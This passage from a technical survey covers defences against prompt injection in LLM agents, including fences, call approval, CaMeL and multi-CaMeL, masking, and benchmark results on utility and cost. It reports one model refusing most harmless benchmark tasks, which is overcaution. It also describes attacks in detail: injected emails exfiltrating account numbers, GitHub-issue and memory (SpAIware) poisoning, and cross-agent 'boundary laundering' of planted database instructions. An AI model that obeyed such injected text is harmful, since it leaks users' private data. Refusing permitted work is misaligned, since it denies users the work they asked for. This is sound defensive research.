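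Neither version measures usefulness, since a verifier that refuses every call makes any agent relatively secure.

### Revoking tools at the first untrusted read

Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, and the email contains an instruction to put her account number in a web address on the attacker's site and fetch that address. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker's server receives the number. The plan doesn't include fetching any pages, so the reference agent wouldn't leak the number.

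A fence prevents this by making the verifier revoke tools when the agent reads untrusted content. The model can still attempt the fetch, but the verifier refuses it. By Dongol's fence theorem, an agent is relatively secure under any plan if, at the first untrusted read, the verifier permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection requests a single call.

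The proof compares the two agents step by step. When the real agent attempts an injected call, the verifier rejects it and the reference agent waits. At every other step, both agents follow the plan. The attacker therefore receives the same messages in the same order from both.

A fence also blocks the plan's own calls to the revoked tools, which makes it unsuitable for the invoice task. The agent has to read the supplier's email before it can pay, so a fence that covers the payment tool would stop it from paying the invoice. If the fence leaves that tool out, the theorem no longer covers injections that ask for a payment.

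Dongol finds the same drawback in a model of a reported attack on agents connected to GitHub. A user asked an agent to look at the open issues in a public code repository, and one issue contained an instruction to publish private data in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Revoking the pull-request tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted content stops the attack, but it also stops the agent from opening a pull request to fix a genuine issue.

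### Early, middle and late fences

The plan can also create a fence itself with a lock that revokes the send tool for the rest of the run. Dongol compares three positions for the lock.

| Fence | Order of steps | What an injected call can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read email, read secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle | Read email, lock, read secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
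| Early | Lock, then read email | Nothing |

The middle fence can still let private data leak. The agent hasn't read the secret when the lock takes effect, but it may have kept other private data from an earlier session, which the model can send as soon as it has read the email.

Relative security comes from research on Spectre and similar attacks, which exploit processors that run instructions before knowing whether they are needed. There, a barrier can go just before the code that leaks, because that code is already in the program. A prompt injection adds its own leaking call, which the model can make at any point after reading the email, so the barrier must take effect by the time the model first reads untrusted data.

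An assistant that handles emails all day eventually needs its tools back. In one of Dongol's examples, a new daily report restores the send tool while an old malicious email is still in the model's context, and the model sends the report to the attacker. The solution is to restore tools only at the start of a fresh session, after clearing everything the model has kept from untrusted content.

Long-term memory can defeat this solution. In an attack called SpAIware, a web page or document made ChatGPT store an instruction in its memory, and ChatGPT then loaded that instruction into every later conversation. An agent remains exposed if its stored memories are treated as trusted, so loading them must revoke tools just as reading a web page does.

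### Approving a tool or an exact call

A fence forbids an agent from using a tool after it has read untrusted content, but an approval allows it. Suppose Alice reads the assistant's proposed reply to an email and approves it. Under tool approval, the verifier then allows the next message, whatever it contains. If the model follows an injected instruction after Alice approves but before the plan sends her reply, it can send private data to the attacker first. That message uses up the approval, so the verifier blocks Alice's reply.

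A limit on the number of messages has the same weakness, because an injected message can use up the allowance first. The limit works only if the agent sends the planned message before it reads anything untrusted.

Under call approval, Alice approves the exact message. An injected call can then succeed only by sending that same message, so the attacker receives nothing else. Dongol proves this for every injection that uses the send tool, provided the model eventually stops following injections and returns to the plan.

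A small leak remains if the attacker can time the agent's steps. When the private data happens to equal the approved reply, the injected call goes through and the reply arrives one step early, so the attacker can infer that the two are equal. That matters little for an ordinary email, and it is a much smaller risk than approving a tool without checking what the agent will do with it. The Codex users who allowed every command beginning with "python" had in effect given that kind of approval permanently.

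### Three verdicts on the dual-LLM pattern

In the dual-LLM pattern, an injection can't add a call, but it can corrupt the quarantined model's answers. In Dongol's first example, which has no tags, the plan gives the quarantined model Alice's private notes and the attacker's email, asks it for a reply and sends that reply to the attacker. An injected instruction makes the model quote the notes in the reply, so the agent leaks them. A correct reply would have depended only on the email, so the planner could have avoided this leak by not passing on the notes.

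The second example adds tags like CaMeL's. The software marks the notes, and any answer that used them, as private. The verifier blocks private values from being sent to the attacker, so the agent is secure whatever the quarantined model does. But it also blocks every legitimate reply, because the software can't distinguish an answer that reveals the notes from one that was merely produced with access to them.

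In the third example, the plan queries the quarantined model and sends the attacker 1 or 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants, so they pass the tag check. But an injected instruction can make the answer depend on the notes, and the number then reveals one bit about them.

These tags model CaMeL's normal mode. Its strict mode also tags values according to the conditions that led to them, which should close this channel, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work.

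### Assumptions and exclusions

Dongol analysed 25 small example agents and checked the proofs in Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Claude Code helped to write the proofs. The checking rules out errors in the reasoning, but a developer still has to make sure that the real software meets the assumptions:

- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the verifier, and trusted software runs the plan.
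- The attacker can't see refusals. An error message that shows a refused call could reveal the data in it.
- The attacker can't write to trusted sources. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers doesn't qualify.
- The model doesn't decide when to obey by looking at private data or at the verifier's responses.

The fence theorem is limited to one call per injection. An injected instruction that can run several steps and change the plan's variables could replace a harmless value with a secret, which the plan then sends. A fence prevents this only if it blocks those steps' reads as well as their calls, and if the steps run in a sandbox that discards their changes.

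PlanTERS doesn't cover hijacking, where an injection makes the agent act without leaking anything. For example, an attacker could get the agent to delete Alice's files without learning anything about her. The guarantee also doesn't cover the false account number in the supplier's email. The reference agent would pay that account too, because its plan takes the number from the email.

The framework also excludes agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. This rules out the ordinary agent loop, which PlanGuard, SIEVE and AttriGuard all keep. The framework also excludes tools whose replies depend on the request. For instance, an attacker running a search engine would see the query, which might contain private data, before choosing the answer.

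### A programming language with the guarantee built in

The LLMbda calculus, which Garby and colleagues first published in February 2026, is a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation with a model carries a label. Its guarantee covers any program in the language, including code that a model writes during a run, so it doesn't require a fixed plan.

Language models give random answers, so the guarantee concerns probabilities. If two runs differ only in data an observer isn't allowed to see, and both always finish, every outcome visible to the observer must be equally likely in each. If they sometimes fail to finish, the probabilities can differ by at most the average of their chances of not finishing. For example, if each run has a 2% chance of not finishing, the difference is at most 2 percentage points.

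This is a form of noninterference, so it would be too strict without exceptions. The language has an `endorse` command that relabels an untrusted value, such as a category chosen from a short list, as trusted. A reviewer can find each exception in the code. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing a value can't cause a leak of secret data, though it can let an attacker influence an action.

Their work also exposed a gap in CaMeL's tags, which a program like this one illustrates:

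```python
rich = True
small = True
if balance > 10000:
    small = False
if small:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("attacker@example.com", "rich")
```

If the balance is above 10,000, the program skips the line that sets `rich` to false. CaMeL tags a variable only when a line that changes it runs, so `rich` stays public and the program sends the email. Otherwise it sends no email, so the attacker learns whether the balance is above 10,000. A planner that has read only the user's request is unlikely to write this program, but a proof has to cover it.

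Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in the language. Randori practises each task in a simulated environment before acting, so error messages from real data can't influence its program. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the agent had endorsed the file's contents. Without `endorse`, the agent blocks this attack, but it also can't complete genuine requests of the same kind.

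### When one agent's data becomes another's instruction

Many systems divide work among several agents. An orchestrator receives the user's request and calls specialist agents as it calls tools. Each specialist treats the orchestrator's message as its user's instruction.

Securing each part of a system doesn't guarantee that the whole is secure. Alice's email summariser is relatively secure if it has only the inbox tool or only the web-fetching tool, but it leaks data when it has both. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) describes a related problem, in which agents that pass on one another's data act as "confused deputies", programs that an attacker tricks into misusing their own authority. The security firm's attacks worked even when individual agents had strong defences or recognised the prompt as unsafe.

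Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether CaMeL's guarantee survives in a system with several agents. They built an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. The researchers had placed a text in the database that instructed the agents to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

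A simplified version of the orchestrator's program is:

```python
data = database_agent("Retrieve all job applicant information.")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this.", data)
notification_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie on Slack: {summary}")
```

The attack worked as follows:

1. The database agent fetched the records. Its planner never saw them, so the injected instruction didn't change its program.
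2. The orchestrator stored the records in an opaque variable and had its quarantined model summarise them. Its planner didn't see the instruction either.
3. The last line of the program inserted the summary into a message to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treated the whole message as a trusted request. Its planner read the injected instruction and added an email to the outside address.

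Each agent kept to a plan based on input it treated as trusted, so each had control-flow integrity on its own, but the system as a whole didn't because text from the database added an action. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, since untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

They also prove that in any hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents where some tool returns untrusted data, at least one user request breaks control-flow integrity, though not necessarily every request does. The agent with that tool may pass the data to an agent below it. If there is none, it can return the data to the agent above, which may use it in a second request to the same agent. The proof assumes that users can ask any agent to use one tool's result in a call to another tool or agent.

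Separate CaMeL agents still stop attacks that depend on taking over the agent that first reads the injection. In the OMNI-Leak attack, instructions injected into public data direct a database agent to open a private database. That agent's planner never receives the public data, and the attack failed in all five trials.

### Sending instructions and data separately

Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' solution, divides every call between agents into two parts. The receiving planner reads the instruction, while data from tools travels in opaque variables. The orchestrator's last line would become:

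```python
notification_agent(
    message="Send the summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary},
)
```

The notification agent's planner can write a program that sends `summary`, but it can't read its value. The software that runs the orchestrator's program enforces the separation by rejecting any message that depends on a tool's result. It also preserves the data's tags, so a policy can still apply after the data has passed through several agents.

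In a system of several agents, the orchestrator's plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The messages in that plan are also trusted, so the plans of the agents the orchestrator calls depend only on trusted information too. The same reasoning applies to every agent in the hierarchy, so their plans together form one large plan that untrusted data can't extend.

Multi-CaMeL still allows branch steering and false account numbers, as CaMeL does. It also uses CaMeL's software and inherits the tagging gap that Garby and colleagues found. Because of this gap, a message could depend on a tool's result without the software detecting it, so the argument holds for the protocol but not fully for the current code.

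*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes another way to keep agents apart. A sub-agent can still use tools after reading untrusted data, but labels restrict which ones. For example, if it has read an untrusted website, the software stops it from writing to a destination that accepts only the user's data. The sub-agent returns its answer as a labelled message, which leaves the outer agent's label unchanged.

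### Results on MultiAgentDojo

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to create MultiAgentDojo. They divided the tools in each setting among two to four specialist agents and added an orchestrator. For instance, the office setting has separate agents for email, the calendar and files. They ran 949 attack cases for each model and defence. None of the cases used CaMeL policies. The table shows benign utility, followed by attack success rate.

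| Model | No CaMeL | Separate CaMeL agents | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% / 1.5% | 53.6% / 0.0% | 52.6% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% / 0.0% | 73.2% / 0.0% | 66.0% / 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% / 36.1% | 38.1% / 0.5% | 24.7% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% / 24.6% | 42.3% / 0.4% | 26.8% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% / 2.1% | 13.4% / 0.0% | 7.2% / 0.0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% with no CaMeL to 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Only nine successful attacks out of 4,745 account for the difference between the last two, and all nine used boundary laundering. These attacks weren't designed to exploit the boundary, so 0.2% probably understates the risk from an attacker who knows how the agents communicate. The argument about multi-CaMeL's messages is better evidence for it, as long as the software enforces what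 the argument assumes.

Moving from separate CaMeL agents to multi-CaMeL reduces task completion by an amount that depends on the model. The researchers call the reduction modest, but for GPT-4.1 it was about a third, from 38.1% to 24.7%. It was about a tenth for GPT-5.5 and almost zero for Fable 5.

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark as a test of prompt injection, so its figures are hard to interpret. Of the other 45 tasks, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

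Multi-CaMeL caused a smaller additional drop in task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that require several agents. After the researchers removed 29 impossible tasks, multi-CaMeL's completion rate was on average 3.2 percentage points lower than that of separate CaMeL agents. GPT-5.5 completed 87.5% of tasks without CaMeL, 82.1% with separate agents and 79.5% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-4.1 again lost much more, falling from 81.2% without CaMeL to 64.3% with separate agents and 48.2% with multi-CaMeL.

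Most failures occurred because an agent discovered a necessary step only after its program was complete. In other cases, a specialist couldn't find records for the requested dates and sometimes returned records for nearby dates, and the orchestrator's program used them as if they were correct.

A completed task can also have a poor result. In one test that the researchers present as a success for multi-CaMeL, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites, but the planner wrote the feedback before any agent visited the sites. The feedback praised the "clean design" and informative content of a page that, apart from the injection, contained only a short introduction and an email address.

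### Agents that communicate without calling each other

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee applies to a hierarchy in which each agent has one parent and communicates only through calls and replies. Peters-Gill and colleagues think the protocol could extend to agents with several parents if an agent doesn't carry untrusted text from one conversation into the next. Agents that share memory or message one another as equals are harder to protect, because there may be no single point where software can separate instructions from data.

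Software projects already use agents that write in shared places. In *I'll just call you*, Lisichkin examined agents that sort bug reports, proposed code changes and discussions in Google's public `adk-python` repository. An attacker could make these agents post comments containing text the attacker chose. This is more serious than it seemed at first if another agent with greater permissions takes instructions from comments. The comment would appear to come from the project's own agent, with no tag showing that a stranger supplied the text.

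## What the controls cost in completed work

Benign utility combines two drawbacks of a control, which makes some tasks impossible and others more likely to fail. The measure leaves out delay and the labour of writing schemas and policies. Different features of a task predict each of these drawbacks.

| Cost | What predicts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task becomes impossible | The next step, or text the planner must read, is only in untrusted content | Doing whatever a supplier's email requires |
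| Task fails more often | Many steps, or many situations to anticipate | Finding a page on an unfamiliar website |
| Extra model calls and delay | Many separate questions, checks or repairs to the plan | Comparing fifty reviews |
| Developers' labour | Tools with unclear effects, or rules that vary by task | Operating a website by clicking |

Filters can also make tasks fail by damaging text, as ParseData and CheckTool did.

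### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

Computer use is a hard case for planning in advance, because the planner has to choose clicks without knowing what is on the screen. In CaMeL-NOVA, which Foerster and colleagues built on CaMeL, the planner writes every branch before any model sees the screen. Each part of the plan follows three steps:

1. Observe: a quarantined vision model describes the screen, or software reads the page's structure.
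2. Verify: a quarantined model compares that description with a condition the planner wrote in advance, and answers OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. Act: the program uses the answer to choose a branch, then finds the right button or field and clicks or types.

For a request to find this month's forecast for Manchester, part of a simplified plan might be:

```python
screen = describe_screen("Which program or website is open?")
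on_site = verify(screen, "A weather website is open")

if on_site == "OK":
    click(find("the website's own search box"))
    type_text("Manchester")
else:
    open_browser()
```

A full plan is much longer, because each action could leave the screen in several states. The table shows averages for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo and on computer tasks.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer tasks, basic prompt | Computer tasks, CaMeL-NOVA |
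|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that don't run, but a plan without a suitable fallback fails the first time something unexpected happens. On 60 tasks with three attempts each, the basic prompt led to 11 successes and CaMeL-NOVA to 35. The extra branches also create more opportunities for branch steering.

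Part of the improvement came from putting common routines in the planner's prompt, such as how to dismiss a cookie notice or check whether a browser is open. Foerster and colleagues developed these instructions by studying successful plans on OSWorld, the benchmark they then used for testing, so the method may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

In one OSWorld task, the user asks to browse the natural products database, with the browser already open at drugs.com. The right page is several menus deep, under a list of drug categories, and the site's search doesn't return an obvious link to it. An ordinary agent can explore the site, but CaMeL-NOVA's planner has to predict the route in advance or write a search that covers it. Planners often left the site too early and searched the web for a different database.

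### How much performance CaMeL-NOVA retains

OSWorld has 369 tasks in applications such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Foerster and colleagues first ran three models without CaMeL. They then retested each model on the tasks it had solved, this time with the model only reading the screen and a separate planner writing the program.

| Model reading the screen | Tasks solved without CaMeL | Solved with CaMeL-NOVA, one attempt | Solved within five attempts |
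|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |

The claim that CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance comes from the last figure, a pass@5 score, which counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. This is an upper bound on what a user would get, because it assumes that something can always pick out the successful attempt. OSWorld has scripts that check whether each attempt succeeded, but a user's computer does not. The failed attempts might also have changed files or sent messages.

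Foerster and colleagues point out that the planner can write several plans in parallel, since no plan depends on an earlier failure. A selector that chose well among these plans before anything ran could therefore recover some of the difference between 28% and 57%, but they didn't build one.

The comparison is also uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only one attempt without CaMeL, and a limit of 15 steps held its overall score to 37.7%, compared with a published 58.1% at 50 steps. On the other hand, CaMeL-NOVA gets no credit in the table for tasks that it could solve and the original agent couldn't.

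On its own, UI-TARS solved 60 of the 339 tasks that OSWorld can check automatically. With CaMeL-NOVA, it solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three. The reported improvement of up to 19% for small models therefore depends on the extra attempts, and CaMeL-NOVA also had help from a much stronger planner.

Retries help to separate tasks the agent solves only sometimes from tasks it cannot solve. If every attempt had an independent 28.4% chance of success, five attempts would solve about 81% of tasks, but the actual figure was 57%. After 20 attempts, the Claude-based agent had solved only about 73%, so more than a quarter of the tasks may be impossible for this planner.

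### Websites with named operations

A planner can predict its actions better if it uses named operations for each website, such as adding a product to the cart, instead of clicking. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*. They judged that ordinary code could complete 81% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, without a model reading any page. The other 19% needed a quarantined model to interpret text, and no task needed a new plan partway through. These figures depend on every site having a complete set of documented operations, which most sites lack.

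*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, called Baya. Baya writes a program from the list of operations, tests it on mock data and then runs it on the live site. It completed 77.8% of 581 tasks from a corrected version of WebArena. An ordinary agent completed 55.1% through the browser alone and 66.7% when it could also use the websites' programming interfaces.

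An agent that plans in advance can therefore still have high utility, although WebArena includes no tasks that advance planning makes impossible. The extra work shifted to the developers, who inspected each site manually and wrote operations for anything its own interface left out. They also had to document hidden rules. For example, the test shop's documentation marks size and colour as optional, but the shop rejects clothing orders without them. If the developers miss an operation, Baya can't create it during a task.

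Labelling the untrusted parts of a page takes less work than building an interface for it. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace reviews, comments and other untrusted content with placeholders. The planner sees the rest of the page and can ask a quarantined model about a hidden part, but the answer must be a number, a date, a true-or-false value or a choice from a fixed list. On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks with masking as without it.

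On GitLab, a site for software projects, the agent failed when the user asked for text from a hidden part, as in "What new feature is this issue requesting?" Letting the quarantined model return text that the user had approved recovered all the lost utility, but it made the user responsible for spotting injections.

### What AgentDojo leaves out

AgentDojo probably understates how many tasks the controls make impossible. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks need a new plan during the run. AgentDojo's tasks also average 3.5 steps and rarely contain useful instructions from third parties, so a defence can ignore every outside instruction without losing many tasks.

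Their own benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, averaging 7.1 steps. Each task includes at least one outside instruction that the agent must follow. For example, a bank might refuse a transfer above $500 until the agent enters a one-time password from an email. The table gives benign utility, followed by attack success rate.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
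|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% / 37.8% | 51.7% / 20.6% | 60.0% / 11.9% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% / 4.2% | 1.7% / 0.0% | 1.7% / 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% / 1.7% | 25.0% / 1.6% | 13.3% / 0.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% / 0.8% | 36.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 3.1% |

Progent and DRIFT are the verifiers here. Progent uses a model to update its rules during the task. When there were more tools to judge, the model's mistakes accumulated until Progent had blocked almost every useful action. DRIFT drafts a plan in advance, but its validator can accept departures from the plan, which probably explains why it retained more utility than the others.

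CaMeL's score of zero is harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues counted 18 of the 60 requests as specifying every action and value, and CaMeL failed those too. Some of them may still have hidden steps, such as the one-time password, and missing policies could also be responsible. A planner that works like CaMeL-NOVA's might do better, because a request for a password is about as predictable as a cookie notice.

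Verifiers don't always lose this much, as SIEVE's results on AgentLure showed, but AgentDyn's longer tasks give false refusals more chances to occur.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, also finds that most defences can't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. It is unclear how often people assign such tasks. AgentDojo has few of them and AgentDyn consists entirely of them, so a typical user's loss of completed work probably falls between the results on the two benchmarks.

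### Delay, tokens and interruptions

CaMeL seems to increase running time more than token use. In a test on 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, *ToolFence* (2026) reports an average of 6.3 seconds per case without a defence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL, about 13 times as long. In CaMeL's own evaluation, token use less than tripled. CaMeL is slower because it writes a program and repairs it after errors. ToolFence took 10.3 seconds, because ordinary code approves calls that match a plan and a model reviews only the rest.

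He et al. found the same pattern, with CaMeL and IPIGuard by far the slowest defences tested. Baya averaged 327 seconds per task, compared with 60 for the ordinary browser agent. Users could tolerate that delay for a report due the next day, but it would annoy them when booking a restaurant.

Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES to computer use, where it solved 66.7% of the same 60 tasks within five attempts, about the same as CaMeL-NOVA. But FIDES sends the planner the whole history at every step, so it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many. A set of 17 tasks cost $76.07 with FIDES and $5.40 with CaMeL-NOVA.

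Estimates for verifiers vary more. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports that completing AgentDojo's tasks took 0.84 million tokens without a defence, 3.07 million with Progent and 3.45 million with DRIFT. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reports that in tests on small models, DRIFT used almost exactly as many tokens as the undefended agent. A company would have to measure the overhead with its own model and tasks.

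Masking is cheaper. Nikolić and colleagues report that an agent with masking costs 1.05 to 1.84 times as much to run as an undefended one. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, apparently because masking left less clutter on the page.

A design can also complete more tasks by interrupting the user. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) masks untrusted and private content, but lets the planner reveal a hidden value when it needs to. If that value is untrusted, the user must approve any later action that could use their account. SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. The tests approved every request when there was no attack, so they don't measure what happens when a user is busy or refuses.

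### Generating the schemas and policies

Much of the labour is writing rules, which a model could do instead. Xu and colleagues tested Progent with the agent's own model writing a policy for each request, using 15 open models, 13 of which had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. The policies let through attacks on 14 of the models and also blocked legitimate actions, with benign utility falling from 59.4% to 43.8%.

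Few attacks succeeded against CaMeL in the same tests, but it completed only 24.9% of tasks. Its policies were handwritten, while the small models had to write its programs and often failed. Granite-4.2-8B produced no runnable program in 68% of cases.

CapLite, the alternative that Xu and colleagues propose, takes its rules from the tools' existing descriptions. Ordinary code looks for verbs such as "send" or "pay" to identify tools that change something. It treats those tools' recipients, amounts and similar fields as sensitive, and requires each sensitive value to appear in the user's request. No attack succeeded in 13,935 cases, and CapLite used 18% as many tokens as CaMeL.

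This removes nearly all the policy writing, but benign utility was still only 28.1%. In 43% of the failures, the plan lacked a necessary action. The rule also requires CapLite to ask for confirmation when a user delegates a detail, for example by asking the agent to pay an emailed invoice without stating the amount.

Models can also draft policies before an agent goes into use, when people have time to review them. In *ActGov* (2026), a model proposes rules from tool descriptions, records of harmless tasks and examples of successful attacks. A solver, which is software that searches for logical contradictions, then checks the rules for gaps and conflicts. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar method that translates a company's written policies into Cedar, a language for access rules. A solver can show that two rules conflict, but a person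 still has to check that the rules match the company's intentions, such as whether it meant to let the agent pay new suppliers.

Nikolić and colleagues' masking system and Trident both reduce the work lost to schemas by letting the planner choose the type of each answer during the task.

Labelling web pages is harder to automate safely. Nikolić and colleagues removed all the text from a page, so that it couldn't contain an injection, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 identify the untrusted parts from the structure alone. The model found every kind of untrusted element on Reddit but missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. Anything it missed would reach the planner unmasked. Labelling by hand took only 15 to 30 rules per site, so a site's owner could reasonably do it.

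### Whether stronger models close the gap

Zverev and colleagues tested the newest models on 56 tasks across 28 simulated websites. The table combines their results for tasks that depend on hidden data and tasks that don't. "Typed answers only" refers to the masking system without approved text.

| Model | Undefended | SPIDES, all requests approved | Typed answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 68% |
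| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | 56% |

SPIDES only slightly reduced the number of tasks that most of these models completed. The two Opus models scored low without defences partly because their provider's safety filters blocked some runs that contained passwords or phishing messages, and masking avoided some of those refusals. Restricting answers to simple types still reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's completed tasks by about a quarter, so using a recent model doesn't remove that loss. This result is also much worse than in the masking system's original tests, which suggests that the tasks in those tests rarely needed text.

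Better planners seem to make fewer avoidable mistakes. Multi-CaMeL's losses, for example, were much smaller with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-4.1. On OSWorld, three very different screen-reading models scored within four percentage points of one another on the same 60 tasks, which suggests the planner mattered more.

Newer planners don't always complete more tasks. Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 tasks. Within five attempts, GPT-5 solved 12, Grok-4 solved 10, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 5. GPT-5 solved only 3 on its first attempt, fewer than Grok-4 or Gemini 3 Pro, so its lead came from writing more varied plans. Among the 15 models in the CapLite study, more capable models weren't significantly better at writing programs or policies.

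Most of these models are older than those in use in late 2026. Newer planners may well anticipate more, but they still can't use information that a design withholds. Even with GPT-5.2, the bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its correct patches because the planner couldn't read the bug report. On AgentDyn without a defence, GPT-5.1 completed 61.7% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7%, both more than GPT-4o. With CaMeL, all three completed none, so the stronger models lost more completed tasks.
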